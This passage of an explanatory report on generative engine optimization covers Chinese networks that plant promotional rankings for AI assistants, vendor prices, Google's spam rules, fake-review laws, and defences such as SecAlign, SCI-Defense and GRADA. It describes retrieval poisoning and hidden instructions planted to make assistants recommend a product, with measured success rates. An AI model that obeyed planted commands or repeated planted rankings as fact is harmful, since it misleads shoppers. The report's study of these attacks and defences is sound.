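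In the Scientific American interview, Germain cites research in which ChatGPT drew on a company's self-ranked list in "something like 44 percent of cases" when asked for the best of something. He doesn't name the study, so the figure is only rough evidence that these lists are common. He also found self-promotional content behind answers about health and personal finance, where a bad recommendation can do more harm than one for a dehumidifier.

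Agencies in China publish similar lists through accounts with no visible connection to the seller. To map one such network, Tang, Wang and colleagues (*GEOHunter*, 2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. They looked up the other brands promoted by the accounts that published the articles, searched for more accounts promoting those brands, and kept those that showed signs of coordination, such as sharing titles or posting about the same client within a day of each other.

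The researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to them. Those totals are estimates, because software classified most of the articles. A human checker agreed with 89% of the labels in a small sample. Most of the clients sold ordinary goods and services; one, for example, sold dehumidifiers. The accounts often posed as news outlets or experts. On the video platform Bilibili, where the researchers had the most complete records, the median account had nine followers, so the articles evidently depended on being found by search engines and assistants.

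On the network's core Bilibili accounts, articles that ranked or recommended products rose from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Most of the growth came from new accounts. The network also reused titles heavily, and one template for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants the kinds of questions the articles targeted. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages the assistants cited were connected to the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts the researchers had identified, and the higher one includes any page that named the client, even genuine news coverage. In a separate test of 14 clients, eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. With so few questions, that gap was not statistically significant.

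These figures do not show that the articles caused the recommendations, since some clients also had independent coverage. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five product categories and in at most 17% in four others, and the number of articles published did not explain the difference.

The clearest evidence of the network's influence involves one bicycle brand, a client that the network had named in 1,185 articles published through 188 accounts. Many of the articles repeated a ranking of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated the ranking in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

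The CCTV broadcast seems to have changed the form of the articles more than the business behind them. The share of the core accounts' promotional articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, but the number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. In September, the bicycle campaign switched almost overnight to other formats, mainly articles that called the rankings misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing.

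### When planted text could help shoppers

A company may also plant text to promote a good product that few people have heard of. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes how Chenxi Liao, Tony Ke and Xiaoyan Xu used game theory to model the consequences. They call such text "synthetic content", which includes covert top-ten lists and forum questions that a company answers from a second account.

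In the model, a firm sells a product of high or low quality. A good product attracts genuine praise, but a poor one attracts little, so its maker has to create synthetic praise. The assistant treats both kinds alike and recommends any product with enough praise. A recommendation puts the product on the shopper's shortlist but doesn't guarantee a sale, because some shoppers then check its quality elsewhere. If they discover the synthetic praise, they think less of the product, whatever its real quality.

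The effect of synthetic content depends on how bad the low-quality product is. If that product is terrible, synthetic content harms shoppers. A good firm also risks a lot by using synthetic content, because anyone who catches the firm may assume that its product is terrible too. If the low-quality product is only mediocre, a good firm loses less when it is caught, and synthetic content can help shoppers discover good products that lack publicity. Liao concludes that a complete ban could backfire.

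A manufacturer of a quiet new dehumidifier with no reviews might benefit, but the Apollo-9 is nearly the opposite case. The argument depends on shoppers having independent ways to check a product. That check fails if the expert reviews and testimonials they consult are also planted, as they were for the Apollo-9. Liao herself recommends that firms with good products encourage satisfied customers to write about them.

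### Prices and market size

Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had posted 13 articles on five platforms, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. A single purchase can't establish a success rate, but it shows that Doubao can repeat false claims from planted articles, whether or not CCTV's test included it.

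Vendors usually sell longer contracts and make ambitious promises. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one provider promised to get a client into several models' recommendations within seven working days. According to Caixin Global's machine-written summary of its own article, some vendors also work for listed companies and try to shape what investors read when they ask about a company's earnings. These vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of those investors will see the preferred version.

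| Service | Advertised or reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 3,600 yuan ($522) a quarter | Lv |
| GEO subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites | 3,600 to 32,800 yuan for three months | China Media Project |
| Answers to investors' questions | About 50,000 yuan a quarter | Caixin Global |
| Entry-level plans in English-speaking markets | $29 to $2,500 a month | Liu and colleagues |

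The services are not all comparable, since some of the English-language firms mainly monitor answers and help clients revise their own pages. One manager told CCTV that his company could put a client in the top three on any AI platform, but such a promise is hard to believe because the clients that Tang and colleagues studied had uneven results.

Estimates of the market's size differ widely. iiMedia Research, a Chinese firm whose figures Lv reports, put the global GEO industry at $11.3 billion in 2025, including $5.1 billion in China, and expects it to reach $266.3 billion by 2030. Global Info Research, which Caixin Global cites, forecasts $7.3 billion by 2031, with growth of 33% a year. That rate implies about $1.3 billion for 2025, roughly a ninth of iiMedia's estimate. The two firms probably count different activities as GEO, so neither figure reliably measures how much sellers spend on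 planted articles.

Sellers may keep paying even if they dislike the practice. According to China Media Project, the founder of one Chinese agency told CCTV that his clients "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning" while doing it themselves. Nestaas and colleagues found much the same dilemma in their experiments. A business that asks an assistant to help it choose an agency may also get a planted answer. When Tang and colleagues asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network had promoted.

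## Google's 2026 spam rule and other defences

Google widened its definition of spam on 15 May 2026, the same day it told site owners that nobody needs to rewrite content for AI. The old definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, points out that the change applied existing prohibitions to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and created no new ones.

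Several of those prohibitions fit techniques that sellers use on assistants:

- **Hidden text** includes white text on a white background and text in a font size of zero.
- **Scaled content abuse** means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value for users.
- **Cloaking** means showing search engines one version of a page and people another. According to PPC Land, Google and Bing had already warned in February 2026 that this includes special pages for AI crawlers.
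- **Keyword stuffing** includes long lists of cities that a seller hopes to rank for.
- **The site reputation policy** covers outside content that a trusted site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well.

The policy does not name self-ranked lists, invented statistics or fake product reviews, although Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects. Google's policy page also has no category for "inauthentic mentions" of a brand, though PPC Land lists them among the prohibited practices. The wording PPC Land quotes says that seeking such mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", which is advice rather than a ban.

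A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google's software finds most violations, and a human reviewer can impose a penalty called a manual action. If a site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may remove more of its pages or bar it from features such as Top Stories.

Google's treatment of pages that exploit a host site's reputation now depends on where the searcher is. Google published its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) on 28 August, after talks with the European Commission, which had opened an investigation into the policy. In the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Google can only rank the part of the site containing such pages separately, on its own merits. Elsewhere, it can still demote the pages by manual action. A dehumidifier advertorial on a trusted news site could therefore be penalised in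 searches from New York, but only lose the benefit of the site's reputation in searches from Paris.

### Enforcement since May

Google often doesn't disclose what its spam updates target, so most of the evidence comes from consultants who watch their clients' sites. Southern (2026) reported one update in late June (*Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope*). Another finished on 21 August after just over two days, and the consultancy GSQi (2026) saw some sites drop heavily. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays reports that the August update mainly hit mass-generated articles. In October, some practitioners noticed more manual actions, according to *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026). Later that month, Google extended its guidelines to another kind of spam posted by users (Montti,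 2026, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*).

Google's AI Overviews cited self-ranked lists 38% less, according to a finding by the consultant Lily Ray reported in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). The article also reports that 83% of AI answers that used a self-ranked list left out the brand that published it. A manufacturer's list can therefore inform an answer that doesn't recommend its product. But judging whether the lists help would require a baseline, because an unknown brand might have appeared even less often without its list.

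The May rule may not be the cause. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Hitting Self-Promotional Listicles Hard Again?* (2026) described sites with these lists losing rank in March, when Ray already had about 30 examples. Enforcement against a new tactic also tends to be slow. PPC Land notes that Google introduced an update against unnatural links in 2012 and fully deployed its current link-spam detector only in December 2022. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation is hard to stop at the source.

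Google's power is also limited to its own results. The threat of a penalty deters a manufacturer whose customers arrive through Google, but not one whose customers ask ChatGPT or Doubao, because Google doesn't decide what those assistants retrieve. A "Summarize with AI" link needs no search ranking. Even within Google, the penalty falls on the site that hosts the text. If Google delists an article planted on somebody else's site, the manufacturer's own pages may be unaffected, and the vendor can open another account. Hu's model predicts that defences deter most reliably when they raise the cost of an attack, and replacing a throwaway account adds almost nothing to that cost.

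### Laws in force and proposals

China had no specific regulations for GEO services when Cheng reported on the Apollo-9 broadcast two days after it aired, though its market regulator had recently listed AI-generated content among the priorities in its work plan for digital advertising. Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China proposed a law against deliberately polluting AI data sources and a "white list" of trusted sites. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by defending their models. The trade continued, and in September the network that Tang and colleagues studied was still publishing through as many accounts as before.

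The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear labels on paid advertisements. In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that GEO undermines this requirement because promotional text enters the answer as evidence. The shopper sees a recommendation with reasons and no "sponsored" label.

Fake reviews are illegal in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In the US, an FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bars a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans both fake reviews and paid editorial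 content that doesn't disclose the payment.

These laws would cover CORE's review by an imaginary air-fryer owner if a seller published it, whether a person or a model read it first. They would also cover many lists that vendors publish through accounts posing as independent experts. Hidden instructions are a harder case, because the shopper never reads them and they may contain no claim about the product. A regulator would probably have to argue that the resulting recommendation was deceptive.

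Wen and colleagues propose that assistants label an answer when its sources show a commercial connection. To avoid false alarms, the label would depend on clear signals, such as affiliate links or the code that marks a link as sponsored. They also want outside auditors to repeatedly ask assistants the same questions, at an estimated cost of $50 to $300 per audit. A company that marks its sponsored links would get a label, but a vendor with a fake expert account would not, so labelling could reward concealment unless platforms also penalize it.

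### Where optimization ends and manipulation begins

Wen and colleagues observe that honest and dishonest sellers both want more visibility but differ in the limits they accept. Martinez sets out those limits in four tests, on facts, evidence, commands and disclosure, and an edit must pass all four. The edit must also keep any qualifications attached to the facts, and the seller may not invent faults in competitors.

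The table applies the tests to a dehumidifier manufacturer's options.

| Text | Facts preserved | Evidence authentic | No commands to the model | Interest disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True noise measurement on its own page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-ranked list on its own site | If the comparisons are accurate | If it tested the machines | Yes | Yes, to readers of the page |
| The same list on a fake expert's account | If the comparisons are accurate | If it tested the machines | Yes | No |
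| Hidden instruction to recommend its machine | Possibly | Nothing to verify | No | No |

The noise measurement passes only if its qualifications are included, so a reading taken at the lowest fan speed must be labelled that way. The hidden instruction fails even if the machine is the quietest on the market, because the instruction replaces the comparison the shopper asked for.

The disclosure test has a weakness when a manufacturer publishes a list ranking its own product. The manufacturer may disclose its interest on the page, but if an assistant repeats the ranking without naming its author, the assistant's users don't see that disclosure. As long as the page is open about its author, it seems fairer to hold the assistant's operator responsible for the omission.

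Matching the user's wording is another borderline case. Nestaas and colleagues note that it can sway a model but is considered good practice in ordinary SEO. A manufacturer whose dehumidifier suits small basements should use the words "small basements" on its page. If the page also claims to sell "the best and cheapest dehumidifier", the problem is whether that is true, and a filter can't tell from the wording.

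Google's policy depends more on why a text was published, which is harder for an outsider to establish. A manufacturer might publish a true measurement solely to be cited. The measurement would pass Martinez's tests whatever the motive, and Google presumably accepts it too, since Google publishes its own guide to optimizing for AI features.

### Training models to ignore planted commands

Developers can train a model to treat retrieved text as data. *SecAlign* (2024) does this by showing the model pairs of answers to the same input and teaching it to prefer the one that follows the user's request over the one that obeys a command planted in the data. The most successful hand-written injections worked on Llama-3-8B 51% of the time before this training, and none worked afterwards. A reminder in the prompt cut the rate only to 35%, and on the older Llama-7B it raised the rate from 75% to 79%.

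*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applies the approach to newer models and to agents that use tools. On AgentDojo, a test that plants commands in the data agents process, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.6-27B fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

This training addresses only instructions, so it would do little against the false evidence that swayed models in the tests by Chen and colleagues. It would also do little against the requests in "Summarize with AI" links, which reach the model as if the user had written them.

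### Filters for unnatural text

A string tuned token by token often looks like gibberish, which a filter can measure as perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln Pr(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁))

Here *x*ₜ is the *t*-th of *n* tokens, and the probabilities come from a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for jumbled fragments.

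*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that scores text ten tokens at a time, so that a long description doesn't mask a short string. The filter caught only 2.8% of CORE's reasoning texts and 5.4% of its reviews, because they are fluent. It caught 22% of strings from StealthRank, which tunes text to look natural as well as to rank highly.

A filter for length worked much better, but only against CORE's full-length text. Listings with that text had a median of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest ones, and flagging long listings caught more than 80% of them. When the researchers cut the additions to a normal length, the filter did no better than chance, but the shortened text put its product in the top three in at most 19% of trials, compared with 51% at full length. CORE's effect therefore seems to depend on length, although cutting the text also removed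 arguments.

### Detecting persuasion

SCI-Defense also has a language model score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, unfavourable comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. The strongest device largely decides the result. If its score *m* is at least 0.65, the listing's overall score is at least

0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65)

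A device rated 0.8 gives 0.59, which exceeds the threshold of 0.55. One rated 0.7 gives 0.53, which usually doesn't. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so a seller can appeal.

| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Fake social proof | 100% |
| CORE reviews | 96.2% |
| CORE reasoning | 89.6% |
| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Invented citations | 12.7% |
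| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| More authoritative tone | 2.1% |
| List of every conceivable use | 0.8% |
| Honest text | 1.2% |

SCI-Defense blocked 449 of the 467 CORE texts that had pushed a product or page into the top three. It was much weaker on web pages than on Amazon listings, detecting only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews on web pages. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, which may have made the attacks easier to recognize. The laboratory behind CORE also developed SCI-Defense, and the related GEO platform TopCited.AI has deployed it, so commercial interests overlap too.

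The judge is designed not to check whether claims are true. It could flag a real customer's review that compares three dehumidifiers and firmly recommends one, and would probably miss an invented noise measurement. Yu and colleagues recommend adding a second check that compares claims with the product catalogue. *GuardAgent* (2026) proposes a detector for recommendation systems that updates its own rules as attacks change, but new rules can't establish whether a measurement is genuine either.

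### Detecting optimized pages

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect optimization itself, which is difficult because so many honest pages now contain AI-written text. They collected human-written pages from before October 2022, had models polish or rewrite them for purposes other than GEO, and applied eight kinds of GEO to both the originals and the AI versions.

Existing detectors often confused AI writing with optimization. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged honest pages written by AI at a rate 77 percentage points higher than those written by humans. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 98.7% of texts with blatant preference manipulation, but only 3.7% of pages that people had optimized by hand.

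The researchers then trained a detector on pairs of pages. Its score had to rise by a set margin when a page was optimized and stay about the same when a model only corrected the grammar and phrasing. This raised accuracy from 83.9% to 93.1%. The published figures imply that the detector still flagged about 12% of honest AI-written pages and 1% of honest human-written pages.

That difference could distort the team's estimate of how common GEO is. The detector flagged 8.9% of the 10,095 pages retrieved for real queries, and 16.4% of those modified in 2026. Newer pages are more likely to contain AI-written text, so false alarms could account for much of the apparent rise.

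Even a perfect detector of this kind would not identify manipulation, because adding a true statistic to a page is the same optimization as adding a false one. Only the page with the false statistic fails Martinez's tests.

### Comparing sources with one another

Some defences look for a page that doesn't fit with the others. GRADA, a reranking method by Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, retrieves ten documents and links those with similar content. The strength of each link is

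*w*ᵢⱼ = max(sim(*i*, *j*) − α[sim(*i*, *q*) + sim(*j*, *q*)], 0)

Here sim measures similarity, *i* and *j* are two documents, *q* is the question, and α is 0.4. Suppose two honest pages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to the question. Their link is 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4. A planted page that copies the question might have a similarity of 0.9 to the question but only 0.35 to an honest page. The formula gives 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.4 = −0.21, and because this is negative, the link between those two pages is set to zero. The system then passes scores along the links, much as Google's original PageRank did, and keeps the five best-connected documents.

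When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one set of factual questions, planted false answers succeeded 55.7% of the time without the defence and 3.0% with it. Accuracy on questions without planted pages rose from 58.6% to 62.0%. On questions that require combining facts from several pages, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 50.0%, because useful pages may have little in common.

The main tests used one planted document per question, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when most of the documents are planted. A network that publishes the same ranking through 188 accounts could make the honest review look like the outlier. The formula also penalizes pages for resembling the question, which SEO has long encouraged.

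*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a voting defence that divides the retrieved passages into groups, has a model answer separately from each group, and combines the answers. If ten pages form five groups, one planted page can corrupt only one of the five answers. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version that combines keywords cut the planted answer's success rate to 2.0%, but accuracy without planted pages fell from 58.6% to 48.0%.

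Nestaas and colleagues doubt that voting would work when the assistant has to choose between products. Most pages agree on who holds a public office, so the majority answer is usually right. But five manufacturers may each promote a different dehumidifier, and independent reviewers can disagree for good reasons. Voting would also tend to favour brands that many sites already mention, even if only one page mentions the machine that best suits a small basement.

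### Showing what drove the choice

An assistant could instead show which text led it to recommend a product. A shopper might then notice that the recommendation was based on an unsupported boast. Wen and colleagues suggest a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows alternative evidence, so users can also see what a different search would have found.

Nestaas and colleagues see three problems with explaining a model's choices to users. Nobody has a reliable way to trace a choice to its sources, users may not want to check the explanations, and sellers could use them to learn what persuades the model. Few users would probably check, since they seldom open the sources behind an AI Overview. Explanations may be more useful to platform staff and honest competitors, who have a stronger reason to investigate.

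### What strict filters cost small sellers

Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion may penalize small publishers legitimately describing their own products, while a lenient one favours companies that can publish in bulk. A famous brand can rely on a plain product page because the model already has information about it. An unknown manufacturer has to explain why its machine is worth considering, and that explanation may resemble the persuasion a filter is designed to catch. A white list of trusted sites would exclude the manufacturer entirely unless one of those sites wrote about it.

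Yu and colleagues blocked most attacks by paraphrasing or shortening every listing before ranking, but this also pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest products out of the top three. SCI-Defense, which demotes only flagged listings, displaced 0.6% of honest products.

Even a low error rate affects many honest sellers when manipulation is rare. Suppose a marketplace has a million listings and 1% contain CORE-style text. At the rates Yu and colleagues report, SCI-Defense would catch about 9,300 of the 10,000 manipulated listings but also demote about 11,900 honest ones. Their more aggressive setting would catch roughly 400 more manipulated listings and demote nearly 13,000 more honest ones. A large company can assign someone to appeal a demotion, but a small manufacturer might not realize why its product stopped appearing.
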